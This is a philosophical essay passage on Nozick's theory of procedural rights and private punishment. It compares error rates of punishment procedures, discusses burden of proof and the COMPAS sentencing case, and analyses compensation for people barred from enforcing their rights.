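| Method | Innocent people punished | Guilty people unpunished | Total at 5 | Total at 10 | Total at 20 | Total at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 8 | 180 | 220 | 260 | 340 | 980 |
| Procedure B | 20 | 60 | 160 | 260 | 460 | 2,060 |
| Coin toss | 200 | 300 | 1,300 | 2,300 | 4,300 | 20,300 |
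| Punish nobody | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Hale should choose B and Fortescue should choose A. Franklin should choose neither, because at his ratio punishing nobody has the lowest total. A punishes 420 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, or 52.5 guilty people for each innocent one. Anyone who sets the weight higher than that would do better to punish nobody than to use A. Volokh quotes a complaint by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, that writers had competed for public applause by naming ever larger numbers, until some of them demanded absolute certainty and so, in effect, no punishment at all.

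A ratio at the other extreme also makes it better to have no procedure. Volokh reports that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck supposedly thought it better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one guilty person to escape. At that ratio, punishing an innocent person counts a tenth as much as freeing a guilty one, so B scores 62, and punishing all 1,000 of the accused without inquiry scores 40.

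Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the penalty. Hale, Fortescue and Maimonides were talking about execution, which can't be undone, while Rosa means to lock Sam up for a month. Nozick allows that a system may set different limits for different crimes. In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), Daniel Epps argues that Blackstone's principle became prominent largely because death was then the only penalty for many crimes, and that no fully persuasive justification for it remains. He adds that the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and might even leave them worse off. The example suggests one way this could happen. A acquits 392 innocent people and 180 guilty ones, so nearly a third of those it acquits are thieves, compared with about one in seven under B. Neighbours may therefore go on suspecting an innocent person whom A acquits.

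According to *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, nobody contends that courts should free exactly ten guilty defendants for each innocent one they convict. But Nozick does apply a ratio to the totals. He says that if we knew the error rates, we would choose the procedure whose long-run ratio of the two errors is closest to the highest ratio we accept, without exceeding it. Presumably he means guilty people freed for each innocent person punished. That ratio is 22.5 for A, 3 for B and 1.5 for the coin toss. With a limit of ten, his rule selects B. But a procedure can have a low ratio because it punishes a great many innocent people. With a limit of two, the rule therefore rejects A and B and selects the coin toss, although the coin toss makes both errors more often than either of them.

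It makes more sense to read the ratio as the number of extra guilty people one would free to spare one more innocent person. At a ratio of ten, A and B tie. Read this way, the ratio can also guide somebody who has only one suspect. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, it makes sense to punish only when the odds of guilt are better than ten to one, a probability of about 91 percent. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, derive numerical standards from the ratios that courts have endorsed, and urge judges to give jurors the number. With a ratio of ten, Rosa would need to be about 91 percent sure that Sam robbed her, and her evidence is unlikely to make her that sure. Following this rule would not ensure that ten guilty people go free for every innocent person punished, because that also depends on how good the evidence is and how many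 of the accused are guilty.

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Volokh also quotes, compared Blackstone's maxim to giving soldiers bad guns so that they would miss ten enemies rather than hit one friend. He thought everything depended on what the guilty men had been doing, and something on how the innocent man came under suspicion. We can confirm the second point with A and B. If the accusers were careless and only 300 of the 1,000 accused are guilty, A punishes 14 innocent people and frees 90 guilty ones, while B punishes 35 innocent people and frees 30 guilty ones. Replacing B with A frees fewer than three more guilty people for each innocent one spared, so A is much better by Blackstone's ratio of ten to one and better even by Hale's five to one. Someone who accuses people as readily as Rosa does therefore needs a more cautious procedure than someone who accuses people only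 after a long investigation.

### A lottery among the convicted

Nozick argues that protecting the innocent by putting no limit on how many guilty people may go free would presumably mean having no punishment, because any system that sometimes punishes people will sometimes punish an innocent one. He then says that any procedure can be made less dangerous by spinning a roulette wheel after the verdict, so that each convict has only a one in ten chance of being punished.

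Procedure A convicts 8 innocent and 420 guilty people. If the lottery selects one in ten of them for punishment, on average 0.8 innocent and 42 guilty people are punished, and 558 guilty people go unpunished. A second such lottery would reduce the average number of innocent people punished to 0.08. A right to the least dangerous known procedure would therefore rule out every procedure that punishes anybody, because adding another lottery would always make it less dangerous.

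The lottery also does not help identify who is guilty. Just under 2 percent of the people A punishes are innocent, with or without the lottery. If the agency objects that Rosa is in no position to know that Sam robbed her, it should not be reassured when she offers to spin a wheel before locking him up, because her evidence against him would be no better than before.

Adding the lottery to A looks like an improvement if punishing an innocent person is counted as bad enough. It spares 7.2 innocent people and leaves 378 more guilty people unpunished, which is 52.5 for each innocent person spared. If we follow Franklin and count punishing one innocent person as equal to leaving a hundred guilty people unpunished, the lottery lowers A's total from 980 to 638. But the lottery is never the best choice, because each further lottery would free guilty and innocent people in the same ratio. Anyone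 who thinks one lottery improves on A therefore has the same reason to keep adding lotteries until nobody is punished.

### What each person has to fear

Volokh ends with a story in which a British lawyer tells a Chinese law professor that the British think it better for ninety-nine guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be executed. The professor asks, "Better for whom?" The totals above don't answer this question because they add everyone's losses together. Nozick imagines each person asking which procedure would be better for her.

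A person choosing a procedure reasons that stronger safeguards make it less likely that she will be punished for something she did not do. They also let more guilty people go, which weakens deterrence and makes it more likely that she will be a victim of crime. She wants the system with the least total expected harm to her from wrongful punishment and crime, not counting any harm she has earned. If she thinks the two equally bad, she should keep adding safeguards until the next one would raise her chance of being a victim by more than it would lower her chance of wrongful punishment.

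Suppose that replacing A with B would raise a person's yearly chance of wrongful punishment by 1 in 1,000 but lower her chance of being robbed by 3 in 1,000, because more thieves would expect to be caught. She should want B if she dreads the two equally, but A if she thinks wrongful punishment is five times as bad as robbery. Nozick sees no reason to expect such people to converge on one procedure. He adds that people may disagree about how serious the two wrongs are even when the same physical thing would happen to them, such as being locked up for a month by a kidnapper or by a mistaken court. Some people also think it important in itself that the guilty are punished, and will accept a greater risk to themselves to bring it about. Nozick very much doubts that the law of nature settles how much all this should count.

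He does not mention here that people differ in their chances of being robbed or punished, as well as in how much they fear each. A shopkeeper with a full till has more to gain from B than a labourer who owns nothing worth stealing. A newcomer whom the neighbours suspect whenever something goes missing has more to lose from it. Even if all three feared punishment and robbery to the same degree, they would still have reason to choose different procedures.

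Larry Laudan defends a comparison close to this one in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008). He thinks it is a mistake to set standards of proof by Blackstone's ratio. He would instead judge a system by comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with the risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court wrongly acquitted. The advantage of this comparison is that it considers what freed people go on to do. A count of errors is the same whether the 120 extra thieves whom A releases never steal again or rob half the town.

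The legal scholar Keith Findley objects to such comparisons. Quantitative Jurisprudence quotes his argument that, in a free society, it is far worse for a government to deprive people of life or liberty deliberately than for a private person to commit a crime and escape punishment. There is no government where Rosa lives, but part of the objection still applies. Locking up an innocent man violates his rights, whereas letting a thief go violates nobody's, since Locke gives people a right to punish and not a duty to. Nozick himself refuses to punish one innocent man to prevent worse violations by a mob, so he can hardly justify punishing 12 more innocent people by pointing to the thefts it would prevent. Having each person weigh only her own risks doesn't by itself answer the objection, because it tells her which risks she would accept for herself, and she would need a further argument to impose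 the same risks on Sam.

*Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) reports national surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, in which a majority thought false convictions and false acquittals equally bad and a sizeable minority thought false acquittals worse. If both groups applied their answers to the example, they would choose B, which makes 80 errors to A's 188. Epps, in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, describes Blackstone's principle as requiring fewer false convictions even if that means more errors overall, so on that principle A is the better procedure. Given the survey answers, an agency that insisted on A could not claim to be applying a standard that everybody shares. But a survey can't show that most people are right, and a person might answer differently after a false accusation.

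### Why rights do not supply a threshold

People's rights might fix an acceptable level of risk, regardless of what those people fear. Nozick asks how probable a violation of someone's rights must be before the risk itself violates them. This threshold could be lower for more serious harms. On the most natural version of this idea, an act violates a person's rights if its expected harm to him (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reaches some fixed value.

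If the punishment is 30 days in the locked room, an innocent person accused under A faces an expected 0.6 days there, compared with 1.5 days under B and 15 days with the coin toss. A limit of one day would permit A and forbid B, and a limit of two days would permit both. To avoid picking an arbitrary number, we might set the limit at the smallest harm that violates a person's rights when it is certain to happen. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If the limit is the harm of losing a pin, A far exceeds it, as does any other procedure that locks people up. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for this tradition to draw the line.

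Nozick suggests in a footnote that the difficulty may come from trying to draw a line on a continuous scale of probability, where any position except zero or one will seem arbitrary. A limit at zero would forbid every risk, and one at one would forbid only acts that are certain to violate someone's rights. A better theory might start from considerations other than probability, and might even forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind. His own epistemic principle looks like a partial attempt, though he does not present it as one, and it too lacks a minimum standard of evidence.

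Societies often decide how much risk to allow from an activity by how valuable it is. Nozick observes that running trains may put a passer-by in as much danger as forcing him to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough chambers, yet people might permit the trains and forbid the game because only the trains are useful. Punishing thieves is also useful, so a society could decide to accept some risk in order to do it. In a state of nature, however, nobody is entitled to make that decision for everyone else.

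The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each person gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return for bearing similar risks from others. A similar agreement about punishment would let neighbours use procedures of roughly equal quality on each other. Nozick objects that Fried's scheme is unfair to some people, such as children who die before they have imposed any risks on anyone. Someone who is often suspected but never punishes anybody would have a similar complaint about a trade in risks of wrongful punishment, because he would bear the risks and get little in return except whatever deterrence the others provide.

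### Tolerating procedures close to one's own

Because he has no threshold, Nozick relies on a rule of toleration instead. He thinks a person may not forbid a procedure just because it is slightly more likely to punish the innocent than the one she considers best, since somebody stricter will find hers slightly too dangerous. This holds even if many other people use her procedure. People in a state of nature must therefore tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own, though they may forbid far more dangerous ones.

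He does not say how large the neighbourhood is or how to measure it. A and B differ by only three percentage points, but B punishes two and a half times as many innocent people. The rule also makes what Rosa may do depend on who lives near her. Suppose that each person must tolerate false conviction rates up to four points above that of her own procedure. If Rosa's procedure had a rate of 8 percent, people who use B would have to tolerate it, but people who use A could forbid it. This is odd for a theory on which a person's rights do not depend on who her neighbours are.

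The neighbourhood would have a firmer boundary if it consisted of all the procedures that someone with a defensible view of how to weigh the two errors could choose over the others available to her. A and B would both qualify, because each is best under some sensible weighting. People who use one would therefore have to tolerate the other, even if three percentage points seemed a lot to them. The coin toss would not qualify as long as B was available.

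This version still needs a judgment about which views are defensible. Suppose procedure C has a false conviction rate of 20 percent and a false acquittal rate of 1 percent, so that it punishes 80 innocent people and frees 6 guilty ones. C catches 54 more thieves than B but punishes 60 more innocent people, so anyone who prefers it must think it worse to free a thief than to punish someone who did nothing. Bismarck would accept C, and some of the minority in Garrett and Mitchell's surveys might. Nozick has grounds to reject it, since on his theory punishing an innocent person violates rights and freeing a guilty one does not. An agency could therefore forbid C by relying on a modest claim about values that most people already accept. To forbid B, it would have to insist that punishing an innocent person is more than ten times as bad as freeing a thief, and nothing in the natural-rights tradition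 supports such an exact figure.

This assumes that people at least agree about how often each procedure goes wrong. Nozick describes two groups who each believe that their own procedure is reliable and that the other's is very dangerous. Each group will conclude that the other's procedure lies far outside the neighbourhood and that it may use force to stop the other group from using it.

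## Handling a procedure whose reliability is unknown

Those two groups have opinions about each other's procedures, but an agency that hears of Rosa's plans for the first time has no idea how good her method is. She has never punished anyone or explained how she picks a culprit, so her method might be as good as procedure A or as bad as the coin toss. Nozick thinks the agency may stop her anyway, because it may forbid a procedure that it does not know to be safe, as well as one that it knows to be too dangerous.

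To see why he adds the second ground, suppose that seven in ten newcomers use a method like A and the other three toss a coin. On average, newcomers would then convict 16.4 percent of the innocent people they accuse, more than three times the rate of procedure B. But most of the newcomers the agency stops would be using methods it would accept if it understood them. This resembles Rothbard's example of a government that restrains individual teenagers because of their group's record. An agency therefore needs some limit on what it may do to people just because it is ignorant about them.

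### What Sam may demand

Nozick holds that everyone has a right to enough information to show that a procedure about to be used on him is reliable and fair, or at least no less so than other procedures in use. The people who use the procedure can publish this information or give it to him privately. Until they do, he may resist or authorize his agency to resist for him. Once he has the information, he must consider it conscientiously. If he finds the procedure acceptable, he must submit, which means only that he may not punish the people who use it.

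Nozick also considers a right to be judged by a system "known to be reliable and fair", but asks who has to know this. Rosa may know that her own method works. If Sam has to know it too, he could block every competent investigator by trusting only tea leaves, or by failing to understand the description of the method. A right to information mostly avoids this difficulty, because others must put Sam in a position to know that the method works, but they don't have to convince him. Nozick adds in a footnote that someone who hasn't yet read about a well-known procedure presumably may not resist it for that reason, though perhaps he should get a little extra time.

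But Sam might read everything and still sincerely conclude that a careful method is unreliable. Nozick first says that Sam may resist if he finds the procedure unreliable and unfair, but a few pages later he says that Sam may resist only procedures that are in fact unreliable or unfair, or that people do not know to be both reliable and fair. The later wording seems better to me because the earlier one gives a sincere believer in tea leaves a right to resist everybody else. On the later wording, the believer's sincerity might excuse his resistance without giving him a right to resist.

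If Rosa answered Sam's demand honestly, she would have to tell him about the man in the lane and the debt, and he would see how weak her method was. The demand is harder on someone whose method is good but depends on secrecy. Suppose Rosa instead relied on informants who would be in danger if she named them, or on a trap that works only while thieves don't know about it. She may have ascertained Sam's guilt from the best feasible position, and so satisfied the epistemic principle, but Sam may still resist her because she won't explain how.

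The right to information is therefore an extra restriction on punishers. Because Sam holds it, it is also a procedural right, and Nozick later says he is unsure whether guilty people have such rights. If they don't, a guilty Sam cannot insist that an accurate investigator explain herself, though his agency could still make her wait while it investigated.

### Advance approval and the published list

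Nozick argues that an agency may not punish people for using a procedure on its clients without its prior approval, though announcing that it will do so could save it a lot of work. An agency has only the rights that its clients transfer to it, and no client has a right to punish people for using a procedure he hasn't approved. If clients had this right, a criminal could refuse to approve any procedure and then punish everyone who tried to punish him. An agency might be less biased than the criminal, but Nozick replies that nothing guarantees this. He also sees no way for clients to create such a right by combining the rights they already have.

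He then describes an agency that publishes a list of the procedures it considers fair and reliable, and perhaps another of those it rejects. He expects the agency to keep the list up to date and to cover every publicly known procedure. He says it would take "a brave soul indeed" to use a known procedure not yet on the list. If nobody dares, the list has much the same effect as the advance approval he has just ruled out.

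A rule of advance approval still differs in principle from Nozick's view. Suppose that Ines, another independent, publishes a careful account of her method, and the agency has not read it when she punishes a client who robbed her. Under a rule of advance approval, the agency could punish Ines without looking at her method, because acting without approval would itself be the offence. On Nozick's view, the offence is using a procedure that is unreliable or about which too little information is available, and the list only tells people how the agency expects to judge. The agency would therefore have to read Ines's account and leave her alone if her method was reliable.

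The epistemic principle supports this result, because it also applies to anyone who punishes a breach of it. An agency that doesn't know whether Ines's method is reliable doesn't know whether she did anything wrong. It may have been entitled to make her wait, but it isn't entitled to punish her afterwards for a wrong it hasn't established. It would have a better case against someone who had refused to explain their method, because it could establish the refusal without knowing whether the method was reliable.

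If the agency always finds independents' methods unreliable when they act without its approval, they will reasonably treat its list as a licensing scheme. To show that it isn't one, the agency would have to examine new methods promptly and sometimes clear a person who acted before it had examined theirs. Nozick relies on clients to make the agency keep its list current, but clients mainly want protection from bad procedures and lose little if a good one waits a year for approval.

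### Who has to prove reliability

Nozick asks in parentheses who bears the burden of proof about a procedure's reliability, but he does not answer. The answer matters most when there is no evidence either way, because whoever bears the burden then loses.

Suppose that Rosa must show that her method is reliable. This seems natural, since she is about to use force on someone and knows her method best. But it takes a long record to show that a method rarely convicts innocent people. To rule out a false conviction rate of 5 percent or more with the usual 95 percent confidence, she would have to try her method on 59 innocent people and clear them all. To rule out a rate of 2 percent or more, she would need 149. Someone who is robbed only once will never build such a record from her own cases, though she could practise on old cases in which the culprit has since confessed, or borrow a method that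 others have tested. An agency with hundreds of cases a year could meet the burden much more easily, even if its method were no better than hers.

If no individual could ever meet the burden, the natural right to punish would be useless to individuals. Varden would give up that right altogether. She argues that procedural rights are incompatible with a natural right of individuals to enforce their rights, and that followers of Nozick can therefore say that only a state can enforce rights without wronging anyone. This would answer the anarchist, but Nozick could hardly accept it, because his agency gets its right to punish from individuals who already had one.

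Alternatively, the agency might bear the burden of proof, so that Rosa could go ahead until somebody showed that her method was bad. This would leave room for new methods. But the less she revealed, the harder it would be to show this, so people would benefit from keeping no records and explaining nothing. Sam would have no protection against someone who decided in private that he was guilty and never explained how.

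The right to information fits better with a divided burden of proof. Rosa would have to describe her method and produce whatever record she had, because nobody else could. If she refused, the agency could stop her from using the method without proving anything more. If she gave an honest account, anyone who wanted to forbid her method would have to show that it was much more dangerous than the procedures people must tolerate. An untested but sensible method would therefore be allowed unless someone could show this.

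Clients would probably find that alarming, since some sensible methods turn out to be bad. One compromise would let a person with an untested method take back money, which she can return if she was wrong, but not lock anyone up. This fits Nozick's distinction between compensation and punishments that people fear. The answer also affects what the agency owes Rosa for making her wait, because Nozick thinks it owes her more if her procedure was in fact reliable.

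Rosa may demand from the agency whatever Sam may demand from her. An agency that puts the whole burden of proof on her must therefore be able to prove that its own courts are reliable.

### What courts can show about their own errors

Even modern courts, with trained staff and long records, can rarely tell how often they convict innocent people. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, explain that if there were a systematic way to tell whether a conviction was correct, the errors would not occur. About 95 percent of felony convictions in the United States come from negotiated guilty pleas, and few of these get any further review.

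People have still claimed that errors are rare. In 2006, Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 percent, a claim that Gross and colleagues call silly. The figure is the number of known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, divided by the number of all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. It therefore counts every undiscovered error as a correct verdict.

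The study examined death sentences because lawyers and courts keep re-examining them for years. Death sentences make up less than 0.1 percent of American prison sentences, but they produced about 12 percent of the known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. The study covered all 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 through 2004. Of these, 117, or 1.6 percent, were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. This percentage understates the rate of error, because many of the others had arrived on death row only recently. Another 36 percent had left death row but remained in prison, usually for life. Once prisoners no longer faced execution, far fewer people worked on their cases, and their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of the rate for those still under threat.

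The researchers corrected for this with survival analysis, which estimates how likely an event is when some people leave the group before it can happen to them. They estimated that at least 4.1 percent would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under sentence of death indefinitely, and they regard this as a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent. In remarks that the Death Penalty Information Center published, Gross said that 138 of the nearly 8,500 people sentenced to death since 1973 had been exonerated, and that the study implied more than 200 others were innocent too.

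The 4.1 percent estimate is too low if courts tend to reduce death sentences when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, because the prisoners who leave death row are then more likely to be innocent than those who stay. It could also be too high, because some exonerations rest on an acquittal at a second trial, which does not prove innocence. Still, the figure comes from following thousands of actual cases, and few procedures have a comparable estimate.

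It also gives the share of convicted people who are innocent, whereas an agency would need the false conviction rate, which is the share of innocent accused people whom a procedure convicts. Suppose courts convict 1,000 people, of whom 41 are innocent. If they also acquitted 779 innocent people, the false conviction rate is 41 out of 820, or 5 percent. If they acquitted only 159 innocent people, it is 41 out of 200, or 20.5 percent. To choose between these rates, somebody would have to find out how many of the acquitted were innocent.

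If Sam could insist on proof that a procedure rarely convicts innocent people, he could therefore resist almost any court in the United States. Nozick avoids this result by also accepting a procedure that is no less reliable than others in use. But two procedures are hard to compare when nobody knows the error rate of either. People would have to compare features they have reason to think prevent mistakes, such as a decision-maker with no stake in the case. Rosa's method does badly in that comparison, though a careful independent's might not.

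Nozick suggests in another footnote that people may accept their procedures only because they don't know the error rates. If so, the right to information has a practical problem, because an agency that measured and published its error rate might lose clients to one that had never measured its own.

### Which procedure an error rate belongs to

Even a complete record does not show how reliable a procedure is until someone decides which cases count as uses of the same procedure. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) raises this difficulty against the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A woman who looks out of her window and recognizes a maple tree is using her eyesight, but also her eyesight in good light, and her ability to tell trees apart by their leaves. These processes succeed at different rates, so the theory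 has to specify which one matters, and Conee and Feldman argue that its defenders have no principled way to choose.

The same problem arises with Rosa, whose procedure can be classified in several ways. She is a victim investigating a crime against herself, and she identified a man from a neighbour's description of his build. She could fairly add that she checked the description against a second clue, Sam's sudden ability to pay a debt. The agency will be tempted to choose the classification with the worst record, and Rosa will be tempted to choose the one with the best. Classifying her procedure so narrowly that it covers only this case doesn't help, because the record would then contain a single verdict, and only Sam knows whether it is correct.

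A broad description can be misleading too. Suppose Ines has tested her method on 1,000 innocent suspects. It convicted 9 of the 900 in daylight cases (1 percent) and 20 of the 100 in night cases (20 percent). Her overall false conviction rate is 2.9 percent, which looks better than B's. But the relevant rate for an innocent man accused of robbing someone at night is 20 percent, so the agency could reasonably let Ines use her method only for daylight crimes.

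This suggests describing a procedure as narrowly as its user can at the time and as the record allows. If Ines can tell night cases from day cases, she should report them separately. The rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because there may be several ways to narrow the description, and each step leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. If she publishes her description before anyone commits a crime, she can't choose the one that suits her case. Nozick does not mention this advantage of the right to information.

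Nozick predicts that a dominant agency will tend to judge even the "same" procedures unreliable when other people run them. The agency may be right. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports registry data on known American exonerations, in which perjury or false accusation contributed to 64.7 percent of cases and official misconduct to 61.6 percent, with most cases having more than one cause. Two agencies with identical written rules could therefore have very different error rates if one had more honest officials. An agency may count its own staff as part of its procedure, but it then needs evidence that they do better than other people. Otherwise it could reject any competitor, however good, just because the competitor's staff are not its own.

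### A secret score at sentencing

A Wisconsin case raises both the right to information and the generality problem. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of further crime by comparing an offender with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. Northpointe, the program's developer, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores without seeing how they were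 calculated.

Bradley (2016), writing for the state's supreme court in *State v. Loomis*, rejected the argument. Loomis had seen the scores, could check the answers about his criminal record on which they were largely based, and could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must also receive written warnings, including that the weighting is secret and that nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

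Under Nozick's rule, Loomis could demand enough information to show that the scores were reliable, but not necessarily the weights. A good study of how often the scores had been right about Wisconsin offenders might be enough, but he did not have that either. Bradley cites a New York study that found the program's accuracy satisfactory, and a 2007 California study that found little evidence that the program measured what it was supposed to measure. A later California report called it reliable, although its violence scale fell below the conventional standard. If these are the only grounds for trusting the scores, Loomis seems to have a good complaint under Nozick's rule.

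The court could reply, with some force, that the scores need only be as reliable as the alternative. Bradley observes that judges and corrections officials have often decided such matters by intuition, and nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the factors. But a judge can at least be asked for reasons, which a lawyer can then attack. Abrahamson joined the ruling in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote separately that a court considering such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That would help a defendant challenge how a judge used a score, though he still could not challenge the calculation.

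A record of accurate predictions would also not show that the scores were fair. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on gender. He had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, although the developer's secrecy kept him from finding out how gender affected the scores. Under a divided burden, the state would first have had to produce the weights or a local study, or do without the scores. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article on the case, argues that the court failed to protect his right to due process.

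The generality problem came up when David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Bradley also quotes a statement in the program's own guide that the program predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. Someone who has never been violent can get a medium or high score for violence because he is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has done badly under supervision. The score may be accurate for people who fit that description, but his lack of a violent history might put him in a safer group.

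The court responded that judges should use discretion and give a score less weight when other facts about the defendant count against it. The state's corrections department similarly expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 percent of cases. This seems sensible, but it means the studies didn't test the procedure used on Loomis. They measured how well COMPAS predicts on its own, and Loomis was sentenced by a judge who had seen a COMPAS score. To find out whether the score makes sentencing more reliable, someone would have to compare the decisions of judges who see it with those of judges who don't.

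## Compensating those who are barred

An agency will sometimes stop someone who would never have punished an innocent person, however carefully it examines other people's methods. Nozick thinks that clients who gain security from the ban owe that person compensation. He works out what they owe, starting with the example of a driver who has epilepsy.

### The epileptic driver

A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Other people can't tell in advance which epileptic drivers will be harmless, so they forbid all of them to drive. Nozick asks why this man should bear the full burden of other people's inability to tell. Where nearly everyone depends on a car, the ban seriously disadvantages him, and he needs money for taxis or a chauffeur. The people who are safer because of the ban must therefore compensate him.

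Not everyone who has to give up a risky activity should be compensated. If I stop you from playing Russian roulette on me, I owe you nothing. The neighbours of a factory don't have to pay its owner for giving up a dangerous process, even a very profitable one. Nozick first tries to exclude these cases by limiting compensation to important activities that almost everybody does, such as driving. But the roulette player can describe his activity as having fun and the factory owner can describe his as earning a living, and almost everybody does both.

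Nozick compares a person's position under a ban with the normal situation. A factory owner who is forbidden to use a dangerous process but has other profitable ways to run his business is worse off than he would have been, but not disadvantaged compared with other people. If the process were his only possible living, perhaps he should get compensation. The resulting principle of compensation requires people who make themselves safer by forbidding acts that "only might harm others" to compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages, to the extent of the disadvantage.

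Nozick has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage, and he admits he is not completely comfortable relying on a principle he hasn't worked out. He adds that defenders of Hart's and Rawls's principle of fairness would receive this coldly if they knew how much more harshly he was about to criticize their principle than his own.

### Why the payment covers only disadvantages

Full compensation would leave a person as well off, in her own judgment, as she would have been without the ban. Nozick requires less. A baker makes his customers better off than they would be if he did not exist, whereas someone who pays a blackmailer gets only what she would have had if he had never dealt with her. Nozick calls the exchange with the blackmailer unproductive, and thinks the seller may charge only for what he gives up by keeping silent. A writer who leaves a secret out of a book may charge for the royalties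 he loses, but not whatever the secret's owner would be willing to pay. Clients who paid Rosa not to use her method on them would likewise gain only what they would have had without her, so she can't demand a share of what her restraint is worth to them.

Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, explains how the payment depends on the kind of exchange. Where both sides gain from dealing with each other, someone who takes without asking owes roughly the price the two would have reached by bargaining, which is normally more than full compensation. Someone who threatens to play roulette on people only so that they will pay him to stop gets nothing. Rosa's case differs from both, because the clients gain nothing from her presence but she wants to punish Sam for reasons of her own. Handfield concludes that the clients owe her only compensation for disadvantages.

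Nozick's argument about unproductive exchange explains why Rosa gets no share of the clients' gains, but not why she may get less than she loses, since the writer may recover all his lost royalties. Nozick recognizes that the usual account of compensation for crossing someone's boundaries would not explain the shortfall either. He leaves open whether the principle follows from deeper ones.

Handfield illustrates this consequence with an independent who loves the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged her. A protection policy would keep her safe, but she would be bored. She is worse off, yet on Nozick's view she suffers no disadvantage, so Handfield infers that disadvantage must be an objective measure that ignores her particular tastes. She may object that money can't replace what she has lost, and he admits that he has no entirely satisfactory answer. His best answer compares her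 to a debtor who is sentimental about her banknotes but must hand them over anyway. Unlike the debtor, who already owes the money, the independent has no duty to refrain from enforcing her rights until someone has justified the ban.

Paying only for disadvantages also weakens a safeguard that Nozick sees in the principle. He says that if a ban disadvantages people more than it benefits those who want it, its supporters will be unable or unwilling to pay the compensation, and so will not impose it. Suppose a ban is worth 20 to the clients, and the enthusiast loses 50 from it, of which only 10 counts as a disadvantage. The clients would pay the 10 and impose a ban that does more harm than good.

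### What the agency owes Rosa

If Rosa can't use her method against clients, she can't credibly threaten to punish any client who robs her. Nozick thinks this leaves her unable to protect herself and disadvantages her in daily life, even if nobody robs her again. The agency could leave her unprotected and pay for any losses, but he expects it to be cheaper to protect her against its own clients. It doesn't have to protect her against other independents, because it hasn't stopped her from punishing them.

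The agency may deduct from Rosa's compensation what she would have spent on protecting herself. Similarly, an epileptic who is forbidden to drive saves the money he would have spent on a car, petrol and insurance, so those who forbid him need to pay only the amount by which his taxi fares exceed those savings. Suppose that a basic protection policy costs 100 a year, that protecting herself would have cost Rosa 30 in money, and that she can comfortably spare another 40. The agency owes her 100 − 30 − 40 = 30. It can give her the money or sell her the policy for 70, and she may choose to go without the policy.

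The table applies the same rule to two other independents.

| Independent | Money saved on self-help | Further money she can spare | What the agency owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| A labourer who guarded her own home | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A merchant who hired a watchman | 30 | 500 | 0 |

The labourer used to protect herself with her own time and effort. Even if her effort was worth 60, the agency can't deduct it and pay her 40, because the evenings she no longer spends guarding her door don't give her money for a policy. She would have to find extra paid work or stay defenceless, and Nozick says the agency may not leave a poor person with only those choices. In a note he asks whether it may charge her for the time and energy it saves her, but he doesn't answer.

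The merchant gets no compensation, although she now spends 70 a year more than before. She can afford the policy without hardship, so her loss is not a disadvantage. Nozick relies on this limit to explain why clients won't leave the agency in large numbers to get cheap protection. The discount goes only to people who would struggle to pay, and it covers only a basic policy against the agency's clients. The more people leave, the more reason others have to stay, since clients are also protected against those who left.

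Nozick denies that this is redistribution, because the clients owe the money for imposing the ban and not because Rosa is poor. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, asks whether everybody who gains security must pay, or only those who endorse the ban. Nozick has a reasonable answer for private punishment. He imagines an agency that also sells a cheaper policy, which protects clients against theft and assault but leaves private punishers free to act against them. Those who buy it have imposed no ban, so they owe nothing. This answer is less helpful where a ban protects people whether they want it or not, as a ban on uninsured driving protects every pedestrian. Rabinowitz argues that Nozick can reach some of his conclusions only by accepting a modified version of the principle of fairness, which he rejected.

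The agency's willingness to pay also doesn't entitle it to choose which of many slightly risky punishers to stop. Rabinowitz raises a puzzle about this limit, in which a man owns several factories that together create a risk that frightens the people living nearby. They may tell him to reduce the risk or shut the factories down. If he sells each factory to a different person, the neighbours face the same danger but may not stop anyone, because no single factory is dangerous enough to forbid.

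### Payment for making someone wait

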